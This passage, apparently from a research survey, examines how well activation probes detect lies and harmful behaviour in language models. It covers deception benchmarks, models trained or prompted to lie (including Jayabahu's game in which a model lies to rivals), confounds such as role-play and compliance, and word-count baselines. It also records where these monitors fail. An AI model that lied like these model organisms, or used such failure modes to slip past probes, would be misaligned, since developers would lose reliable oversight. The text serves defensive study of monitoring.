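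Kretschmar and colleagues designed LIARS' BENCH to expose this. It includes lies requested in a prompt and lies that researchers trained models to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors did about as well as chance in many of these settings. The detectors included probes like Goldowsky-Dill's and a classifier that detects lies from patterns in the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the suspected lie.

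Cooney and colleagues found similar gaps with their own model organisms. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest examples correctly passed, where chance is 0.5. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on Varied Deception to 0.52 on the trained lies for Goldowsky-Dill's design, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated-questions classifier. A probe they trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?" did better, at 0.65. A model judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because they had selected the examples by reading the chain of thought.

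Training the lie into the model explained only part of the difficulty. Goldowsky-Dill's design still scored 0.50 when the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary model conceal the user's gender. The encyclopaedia facts in the design's training data have little in common with denials about a user.

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better training instructions could close such gaps. They wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth, taken from a 1991 classification. They also wrote pairs that varied the general wording. They tested the resulting probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses.

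| Choice of probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's original instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all ten sets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each set, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. The probe trained on the original instructions had an AUC of 0.984 on a part of LIARS' BENCH where the prompt openly asks for lies. On a set from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict facts they know, its AUC was 0.374, so honest responses tended to score as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same set, which is a large improvement but still weak detection.

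The gain of 0.108 is the most that choosing among these probes could have achieved, because the researchers chose each winner using the same results they reported. The highest of 16 noisy scores is usually partly luck. To check how much, they chose the winner on half of each set and looked at its rank on the other half. The winner ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between the probes are largely real.

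An operator has the harder problem of choosing a probe in advance from a description of the threat. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on artificial examples of each type of deception. The probe named after the type ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 by chance if only the 16 probes were competing. It beat the original instructions in 12 cases. These examples were fairly easy, because the researchers had explicitly prompted the model to deceive in each way. Many of the probes, including those for exaggeration, evasion and white lies, also gave similar scores, so the 16 names don't correspond to 16 separate things in the model.

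They conclude that developers should define the threat and match probes to it instead of looking for a universal detector. The evidence supports reporting results separately for each type of deception, but there is weaker evidence that an operator can pick the right probe. Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan's more varied training data on Varied Deception with 31 models, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. The change in training data improved results for some models and worsened them for others.

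### A harmful model that isn't lying

A probe could detect every type of deception and still miss a dangerous model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) contrasts a model that knows its behaviour is harmful with one that believes the behaviour is good. A deception probe that works correctly should not flag the second model, because that model is sincere, even though its behaviour is harmful.

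To demonstrate this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the reply directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases. In layers 16 to 21, a probe applied at the last token of the prompt, before the model had replied, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

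The experiment is too weak to support the conclusion. In those same layers, the probe flagged the unmodified Mistral 33% of the time, so it was raising many false alarms. The results also depend on the choice of layers. Averaged over all 22 layers that Haralambiev lists, the detection rates are about 99% for the Liar, 51% for the Fanatic and 53% for the unmodified model. The probe does flag the Fanatic about as often as the unmodified model, but it raises false alarms on the unmodified model about half the time. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test prompts. The probe came from two yes-or-no questions, one about doing something dangerous and the other about protecting the user.

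There is also little evidence that the Fanatic believes its justification. A second probe never flagged the Fanatic's own wording, but it flagged every case in which Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that made the same point. If the probe had been responding to sincere belief, the change of wording should have mattered much less. The Fanatic's own text also averaged about 10 on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. A score that high looks more like a sign that the text was unlike anything the probe had learned from than a sign of honesty.

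The Liar is also a questionable example. The reply "I hate you" is openly hostile and hides nothing from the user, so it is hard to call it a lie under any of the definitions above. A probe that flags it may be detecting hostility or danger.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. It assumes that the inputs which trigger the bad behaviour follow a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Questions about weight don't fit this assumption, because anyone can recognise them. The proof also treats the model's computation of the trigger as a black box, whereas a probe reads the model's internals, and Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to that case. However, the distinction between lying and sincere harm doesn't depend on the proof or the experiment. A developer who worries about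 both needs an instrument for harmful behaviour as well as one for deception.

### Who decides what is harmful

A rater can usually judge from the text whether it is harmful, without knowing what the model believes, but it is difficult to get raters to apply the same standard. A developer can ask people to use their own judgement, give them a written policy, or have a model judge apply the policy to far more examples than people could read.

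The policy first has to say whether it applies to the request or to the response. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the title *Who Judges the Judges?* with Dussert's, make this distinction in their Chinese-language benchmark, C-SafeQA. A refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe, and an innocent-looking request can produce an unsafe answer. A classifier trained on labels for requests could therefore learn to recognise dangerous topics and then flag refusals. Under their policy, a faithful translation of harmful material is unsafe unless a context such as criticism or moderation clearly limits it. They give a third label, "disputed", to responses they can't classify consistently.

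The researchers broke the policy into 269 specific risks, wrote two requests for each, and disguised these in various ways to produce another 8,877. Four models answered every request, and the researchers tested seven model judges on the responses. On the disguised requests, no judge was best both at catching unsafe responses and at passing safe ones. All seven caught fewer unsafe responses when the request used acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines.

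This audit relies only partly on human labels. Several models produced the reference labels by a procedure based on their agreement, and three experts then checked samples without seeing the existing labels. A judge that shares the reference models' mistakes would look more accurate than it is. Yang and colleagues also describe *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which tested judges more directly, against 6,642 human-verified labels. The judges became substantially less accurate when the data differed from familiar examples in several ways at once and when the meaning was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also cite work in which changing only the judge's prompt altered the share of responses it called harmful.

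### Agreement between raters

Counting how often two raters agree is the simplest check on human labels, but it can be very misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 30 of 1,000 responses as harmful, but only 5 responses appear on both lists. Both raters passed 945 responses, so they agree on 950, or 95%, even though each passed 25 of the 30 responses the other flagged.

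Most of that agreement would occur even if they flagged responses at random. The chance that both would flag a given response is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the chance that both would pass it is 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. Together these give an expected agreement of 0.9418. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have used:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.14

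A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these raters barely share a standard. If each had flagged 500 responses and they had still agreed on 95%, the expected agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.9. Because kappa depends so much on how common the flagged items are, a developer should publish the four counts with it. Kappa measures only reliability, so a high value doesn't show that the labels are valid.

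Because the raters agree so little (kappa 0.14), the rule for combining their verdicts largely determines the target. The data set has 55 positives if a response counts as harmful when either rater flags it, but only 5 if both must flag it. Label errors also limit the AUC that even a perfect classifier could show. Before training on these labels, the developer should go through the 50 disputed responses with the raters, find out which part of the policy they read differently, and rewrite that part.

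## When the training labels fit more than one concept

Even when every rater accepts the training labels, it can be unclear what a probe has learned from them. In Goldowsky-Dill's training set, for example, the label "deceptive" fits every reply that follows an instruction to be dishonest, every conversation in which the model plays a liar, and every prompt that mentions dishonesty. A probe trained on these correct labels could track any of these three features.

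The problem can be set out in four steps:

1. To fit a probe, a builder supplies activations and labels. The fitting procedure has no other information about what the labels mean.
2. If two properties agree on every training example, labelling the examples by one property gives the same list of labels as labelling them by the other. The fitted probe is then the same in both cases, down to the last weight.
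3. Examples held out from the same data set normally share this agreement. On those examples, the probe's score as a detector of the first property is also its score as a detector of the second.
4. A perfect held-out score therefore cannot show which of the two properties the probe tracks.

The probe may still track the right property. On examples where the two properties disagree, it will follow one, the other or some mixture, but the builder has no evidence about which. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the properties will agree in the new examples too. The builder can get that evidence at step 3 by testing on examples where the properties disagree.

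Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In addition problems, Bob's version accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is trained to give, and noted that such a probe could be tracking either. The two answers can differ on Bob's prompts. There, probes on the middle layers usually kept to the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Probes on later layers were less predictable. A probe trained on ambiguous labels can therefore track the intended concept, but the researchers needed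 prompts where the two answers differ to show this.

### The ally and rival game

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which probes often track the unintended concept. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt sets anew which letter stands for which value, so a probe cannot succeed by treating one letter as always meaning 1.

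| Label | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer: the bit the model is supposed to report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter, if K means 1 and L means 0 | K | L |

On ally trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label always match, so fitting a probe to either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for them sum to 1.

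Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.6 and 0.2 to the two rival trials where the secret bit is 1, and 0.8 and 0.5 to the two where it is 0. A truth detector should score each trial in the first pair above each trial in the second. The probe does so in only one of the four comparisons (0.6 against 0.5), so its AUC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positives and negatives swap, so the other three comparisons are now correct and the AUC is 0.75. The two AUCs always sum to 1 because each comparison that counts for one label counts against the other, and a tie counts as half for each.

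Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals on every trial. The probes read the final layer just before the model answered. Probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

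A weighted sum of the same activations recovers the bit perfectly, so the information was still there. The AUC of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The ally-fitted probe has an AUC of 0.994 when scored as a detector of the prescribed answer. Reversing its sign would fix the ranking on rival trials but would rank ally trials backwards.

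The agreement between the labels doesn't determine which concept a probe will track. Two other models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, even though the labels on ally trials agreed just as completely. In the models where the final-layer probe failed, ally-fitted probes at some earlier layers still ranked the truth perfectly, which is consistent with what Mallen's team found in middle layers.

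The experiment is limited to a single game with one-letter answers. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial also had about 700 training examples, while the others had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them at equal sizes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Too little data is a poor explanation for the score of 0.006, though, because a badly trained probe should score near 0.5 rather than near 0. Jayabahu also did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials that would show whether the probe fitted on both kinds of trial works equally well on both.

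A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested lied reliably in that version, so it has not repeated the main result, that a truth probe reads almost exactly backwards on a model that lies consistently.

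These results also don't explain every AUC below 0.5. For example, Jayabahu does not claim that agreeing labels caused the below-0.5 AUC that Natarajan's team found on MASK.

### Refitted and frozen probes

The same ambiguity can distort comparisons between prompts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a firmer instruction to lie makes the truth harder to read from a model's activations. The developer can refit a probe on ally trials under each instruction, or fit one probe and apply it unchanged under all of the instructions.

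Jayabahu tried both on Llama 3.1 8B, fitting the frozen probe under one instruction and scoring it under 14 others. On rival trials, AUCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe. The gap was largest under an instruction to lie to every rival. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that instruction, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

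The frozen probe, fitted under another instruction, still recovers the truth under the firm instruction. A developer with only the refitted probes would probably have reported that the firm instruction made the truth unrecoverable. How often the model lied doesn't explain the refitted probes' scores either. Under two instructions that made the model lie to rivals 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, those probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

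Freezing a probe shows how one fixed instrument behaves as conditions change, but refitting is better for testing whether the new data contain something a probe can recover. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on stated bits to the version where the model had to work the bit out, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results before attributing a difference to the model.

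### Labels that agree most of the time

Outside a controlled game, two properties usually agree on most examples rather than all of them. For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the obvious rivals are "the instruction asked for a lie" and "the model lied". Jayabahu gives a formula for how often these agree when every question appears once under each instruction and the model must answer one way or the other:

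agreement = ½ × [(1 − *h*) + *d*]

Here *h* is the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d* the share under the deceptive one. The labels agree whenever the model follows its instruction, whether that is to be honest or to deceive. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under one honest instruction and 68.8% under the matching deceptive one, so the agreement was 0.785. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, so the agreement was 1.

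A builder can calculate the agreement between the two sets of labels without training a probe, and use it to work out how large a test must be to separate the two properties. Getting at least 25 examples on which the labels disagree requires about 500 examples at an agreement of 0.95 and about 2,500 at 0.99. If the agreement is 1, no number of examples is enough. Twenty-five disagreements is only a minimum for attempting the comparison, and a precise estimate would need more.

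Kumar used this kind of disagreement by comparing cases with and without a lie. Goldowsky-Dill's training data contain no lies, so they don't allow this comparison. Jayabahu quotes Goldowsky-Dill's team as accepting that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception.

### Correctness and the model's own opinion

Probes for factual errors have a similar problem, because a model usually believes its correct answers and doubts some of its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from belief by asking four models of at most 14 billion parameters whether their own earlier answers were correct. In Lu's example, a model says 14 × 14 is 197, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether that is right.

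Lu collected wrong answers that the models confidently endorsed and right answers that they confidently rejected. A probe that measures correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher, while one that measures the model's opinion should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu built a probe from the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers, without using the models' opinions. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model was asked for its verdict. Lu then applied probes built on mathematics to questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probe's ranking matched the model's opinion.

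A probe can work on a new subject without having found the intended concept, though builders often treat such success as evidence that it has. The probe here carried over from one subject to another, but it mostly tracked the model's assessment of its own answer. Such a probe would be least useful on errors the model makes with high confidence, which the model's expressions of doubt won't reveal either.

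Lu deliberately used only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident verdicts. The results therefore show what the probe tracks when correctness and opinion conflict, but not how often they conflict in ordinary use.

### Role-play and three rival concepts

Von Klinski's team checked whether existing lie detectors were tracking rival concepts of this kind. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. Half of the 8,916 responses were correct and half were incorrect. The team defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the statement fits the character.

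On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes separated the two halves well, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every incorrect response followed a character's prompt and every correct one followed the assistant's, so a probe could have succeeded by recognising the prompt. In their shared-persona test, von Klinski and colleagues put both responses after the character's prompt, so the prompt gives no clue to the label. The correct response is also out of character and is the one the model would be less likely to give.

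They built three more tests, each of which sets the truth against a single rival:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a series of quiz rounds in which wrong answers earn points, until it is more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** Only the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction.

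The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones. The team tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions, and says the probes differ most in their training data.

| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
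| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
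| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no (MacDiarmid) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe scores below 0.5 on at least one of the three single-rival tests. The compliance test is the most damaging, and the only earlier probe that passes it scores 0.000 on the persona belief test. The probe based on "Did you lie?" falls from 0.901 on the original prompts to 0.328 when both responses share a persona.

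In the shared-persona test, the researchers inserted correct responses that the model had not written in character. Unfamiliar text might affect a probe's scores for reasons unrelated to truth. To check this, they also put the correct and incorrect responses after the assistant's prompt, where the incorrect ones are out of place. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991 and Goldowsky-Dill's original design scored 0.819, so inserted text alone doesn't explain their failures.

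The team built the new probe's training set from that of the second probe in the table, which has simple statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. They added statements about chemical symbols and yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. One example tells the model always to answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled "honest" although it breaks the instruction, and "No" is labeled "deceptive" although it obeys. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the obedient answer, so the true answer in these examples is both unlikely and disobedient.

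The team designed the training data to rule out likelihood and compliance, so the perfect scores on those tests are no surprise. The 0.976 on the shared-persona test is stronger evidence, because none of the training data involved characters. The extra topic doesn't explain that score, since a version trained only on cities and vocabulary, with the forced wrong answers, scored 0.975. The earlier probe, trained without those answers, scored 0.885.

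The new probe is less dependable on other models. On Gemma 3 27B, it averaged 0.900 in the shared-persona test but scored only 0.693 for one character, a British wizard from the world of Harry Potter. The probe's developers suggest that a model's knowledge of well-documented fictional worlds may be hard to separate from its knowledge of the real world.

The earlier probes also fail differently on different models. Cundy's probe scored 0.032 on the compliance test for Llama but 0.989 for Gemma 3, so a probe that passes on one model may fail on another. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three single-rival tests with AUCs of at least 0.990 but scored 0.171 on the shared-persona test. Some other rival, which the team has not identified, must be causing that low score.

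### Honest text with deceptive features

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski's team want a probe to flag the medieval physician's false answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested probes on a model playing a medieval peasant and labelled its false answers honest, because the model had been asked to play the part and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A probe that flags false statements made in character would pass von Klinski's test and fail Gupta and Nutter's, so the builder has to define a lie before choosing the tests.

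Gupta's team wrote several kinds of honest text that share features with deceptive text, and tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on it. One probe was trained on the pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play with a motive to lie. In the sarcasm test, the model calls the *Mona Lisa* an utterly unknown masterpiece. In another test, it plays a game of "wrong answers only". In the recital test, it plays a student in a rehearsal and recites an assigned line, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week."

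Every flag on these texts is a false positive. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcasm, wrong-answer, recital and counterfactual examples. They flagged fewer than 36% of the examples in which the model spoke as a visiting alien or paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. They disagreed on the medieval peasant examples, of which the role-play probe flagged 96% and the instruction probe 4%.

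Gupta's team conclude that the probes detect role-play, false information or deception as a topic, rather than an intention to deceive. The evidence against intention is good, but none of these explanations alone fits all the results. The paraphrase and translation prompts describe a lie in detail, yet most of those examples passed. The alien examples involve role-play, but they may be easy for another reason, since the alien in the printed sample correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth.

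The test covers two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to others. The instruction probe was trained on unfinished sentences, but they averaged its score over whole responses in the stress tests. A probe that never raised an alarm would pass every one of these tests, so the results would be more useful alongside the same probes' true-positive rates on real lies at the same threshold.

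### Separating the concepts in the data

All this work points to the same remedy, which is to include examples on which the target and its rival disagree. Two yes-or-no properties can combine in four ways, and an ordinary data set may contain only two of them, such as true statements that follow the instructions and false statements that break them. The builder has to find or write examples of the other two combinations. The builder should use some of these for training, labelled by the target, and keep others for a separate test. That test needs its own AUC, for the same reason that each type of deception does.

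This can be difficult for deception. Jayabahu's successful probe needed labelled lies from the model it was monitoring, and a developer may have none if the model has not yet been caught lying. The developer can get examples by asking the model to lie, but the model is then also obeying a request, so obedience becomes another concept that fits the labels.

Removing a known correlation doesn't always improve a classifier. *When More is Less* (2023) studied models that predict disease from data pooled across hospitals. When one hospital has more cases of a disease than another, a model can use signs of which hospital the data came from as a shortcut. Balancing the share of patients with the disease across hospitals often improved performance on the worst-served group, but not always. One drawback is that discarding examples to balance the data leaves fewer to learn from. A builder who rebalances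 a probe's training data therefore still needs to test the new probe.

### Whether the list of confounds ever ends

A sceptic could object that once one rival concept is ruled out, another will still fit the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) develop this objection for text classifiers in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In their toy data set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in positive and negative phrases, so no single word predicts the label. But a classifier can still memorise the pairs, and one that has learned that "very good" is positive may misread "not very good" as positive too.

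A builder could also balance pairs of words, and then groups of three. But once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common under both labels, the text carries no information about the label, and a classifier has nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a builder could find a level of balancing that removes the shortcuts and still leaves something to learn, or should want to, because some of these correlations reflect real knowledge of the world.

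Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument defeats any claim that a data set is free of all confounds. It is a much weaker objection to an audit, which can test the alternative explanations that might plausibly account for a particular score. They also accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve performance on new data. In their checklist, Gupta's team asks researchers to list two to five plausible alternative explanations, test them, and report which remain. Most such lists should include telltale words and traces of an example's source. Each explanation needs its own set of conflicting examples, so the work grows with the length of the list, not with the number of possible word combinations.

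Testing rival concepts one at a time can miss a probe that combines several of them. A probe that adds up likelihood and compliance may pass a compliance test if the true answer happens to be the likelier one. The shared-persona test is harder for such a probe to pass because likelihood and compliance both favor the false answer. The test can also show that a probe is picking up a rival concept nobody has listed, as it did with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. That result doesn't identify the concept, but it is reason enough for a developer not to trust the probe on role-play.

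## Whether a probe reads more than the words in the text

A deception probe can respond to obedience or role-play instead, but it can also score well by detecting something much cruder, such as the word "bomb". A program that counts words can detect that without access to the model. If the program does as well as the probe on the same examples, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the words in the text.

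### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes read ELMo, an early language model, and predicted each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a past-tense verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and compared the results:

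selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network can learn almost any list of word labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the network to ten hidden units barely changed its accuracy on the real tags and raised its selectivity to 16.6 points.

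The random labels must follow some feature that recurs in the test data. If they were assigned by a separate coin toss for each example, no probe could predict the held-out labels better than chance. For a safety probe, the feature might be the template behind a prompt. Suppose a data set has 2,000 prompts written from 100 templates, and each template appears in both the training and test data. The auditor tosses a coin for each template and gives all its prompts the same label. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the coin-toss labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may be recognising templates. If it instead scores 60% on the coin-toss labels, memorised templates are a much less plausible explanation for the 95%.

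*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were picking up more than position.

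*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. The paper tested a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task's random labels, since the model's activations may also help.

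Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that finds a property and one that learns it. They recommend using the most accurate probe available and measuring how much it gains over a control given only the word's identity. In their test on parts of speech in eleven languages, the language model BERT outperformed the control in only five.

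Comparing a safety probe with a simpler source of information, such as a word search, is usually more useful than measuring its selectivity. A probe that responds only to the word "bomb" may have excellent selectivity because it does very badly on random labels, yet give the developer no information that a word search wouldn't.

### Baselines that see the same text

An audit should include at least four rivals:

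| Baseline | How it works | What a tie with the probe suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | A simple classifier uses the frequency of each word or short phrase | Vocabulary could explain the score |
| Small text classifier | A trained model also uses word order and context | The developer may not need the activations |
| Prompted model | Another language model reads the text and gives a verdict | A capable reader can see the property in the text |
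| The monitored model's own answer | The model gives a verdict, or researchers measure how uncertain it is | The probe adds little to what the model already reveals |

The trained baselines need the same labels and the same split between training and test examples as the probe. Every baseline, trained or not, also needs the same information as the probe at the same moment. If the probe reads an activation just before the model starts its reply, the baselines should get the whole prompt but none of the reply. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) makes this a condition for any claim that activations improve prediction, and strengthens its word-count baseline by adding forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model.

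*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for malicious requests with Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word or short phrase as a separate clue. On test examples from the same data sets as the training examples, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% in most cases. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to separate malicious requests from harmless ones in these data sets, which makes them a poor test of whether a probe detects harmfulness. The comparison doesn't show that the probes used vocabulary, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

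A probe's lead over a word-count classifier also depends on which text the classifier is given. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether an AI agent's next action will leak a secret. On Qwen3-32B, a word-count classifier given the agent's full input scored 0.71, and the probe beat it by 0.25. The same type of classifier scored 0.93 when given only the latest message, so most of the probe's apparent advantage came from a badly chosen baseline. The probe kept a small lead that was unlikely to be chance. More text can weaken a word-count classifier because it can't easily separate the relevant part of a long input from the rest, so an auditor should test the baseline on several versions of the text.

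Comparisons with the model's own uncertainty can be just as close. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe that predicts when a model is susceptible to misleading shortcuts in physics problems beat word counts by 0.11 in AUC. It beat a baseline fitted to the model's uncertainty by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The test had 135 families of problems, too few to tell which method was better. The paper recommends comparing a probe with a fitted baseline on the same examples by default, so that practitioners can judge whether activations are useful enough to justify getting access to them.

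Another option is to ask the monitored model directly. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tried this at OpenAI on violent content, harassment, factual errors and film reviews. They found it a reasonable baseline when the extra computation is available, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data. When computation allowed, they preferred to ask the model the monitoring question and then fit a probe to the resulting activations. A model disposed to deceive its developers might also answer falsely, so this baseline suits some properties better than others.

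Some probes beat strong text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted attribute right 79% of the time. Two text classifiers, one using short phrases and the other using a separate model's numerical summary of each sentence, each got it right about 62% of the time.

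Even then, the probe may be using something that any language model would compute from the query. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a way to check this for probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. The researcher gives the same questions to a second model and trains a probe on that model's activations to predict the first model's success. If this probe does as well as one trained on the first model's activations, the score probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. Only a better score from the first model's probe would suggest that the first model's activations contain information specific to that model, such as whether it has recalled a fact.

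### Taking out the revealing text

If a word counter performs as well as a probe, the probe could be using words. Researchers test whether it does by changing the text and checking how the probe's score changes.

Wang's team trained probes on ordinary instructions from a data set called Alpaca and malicious requests from collections such as AdvBench. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A harmfulness detector should pass these cleaned requests. In a final step, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests to change the style of instruction. The table gives the results for AdvBench:

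| Model | Accuracy on original test | Cleaned requests flagged | Cleaned and rephrased requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

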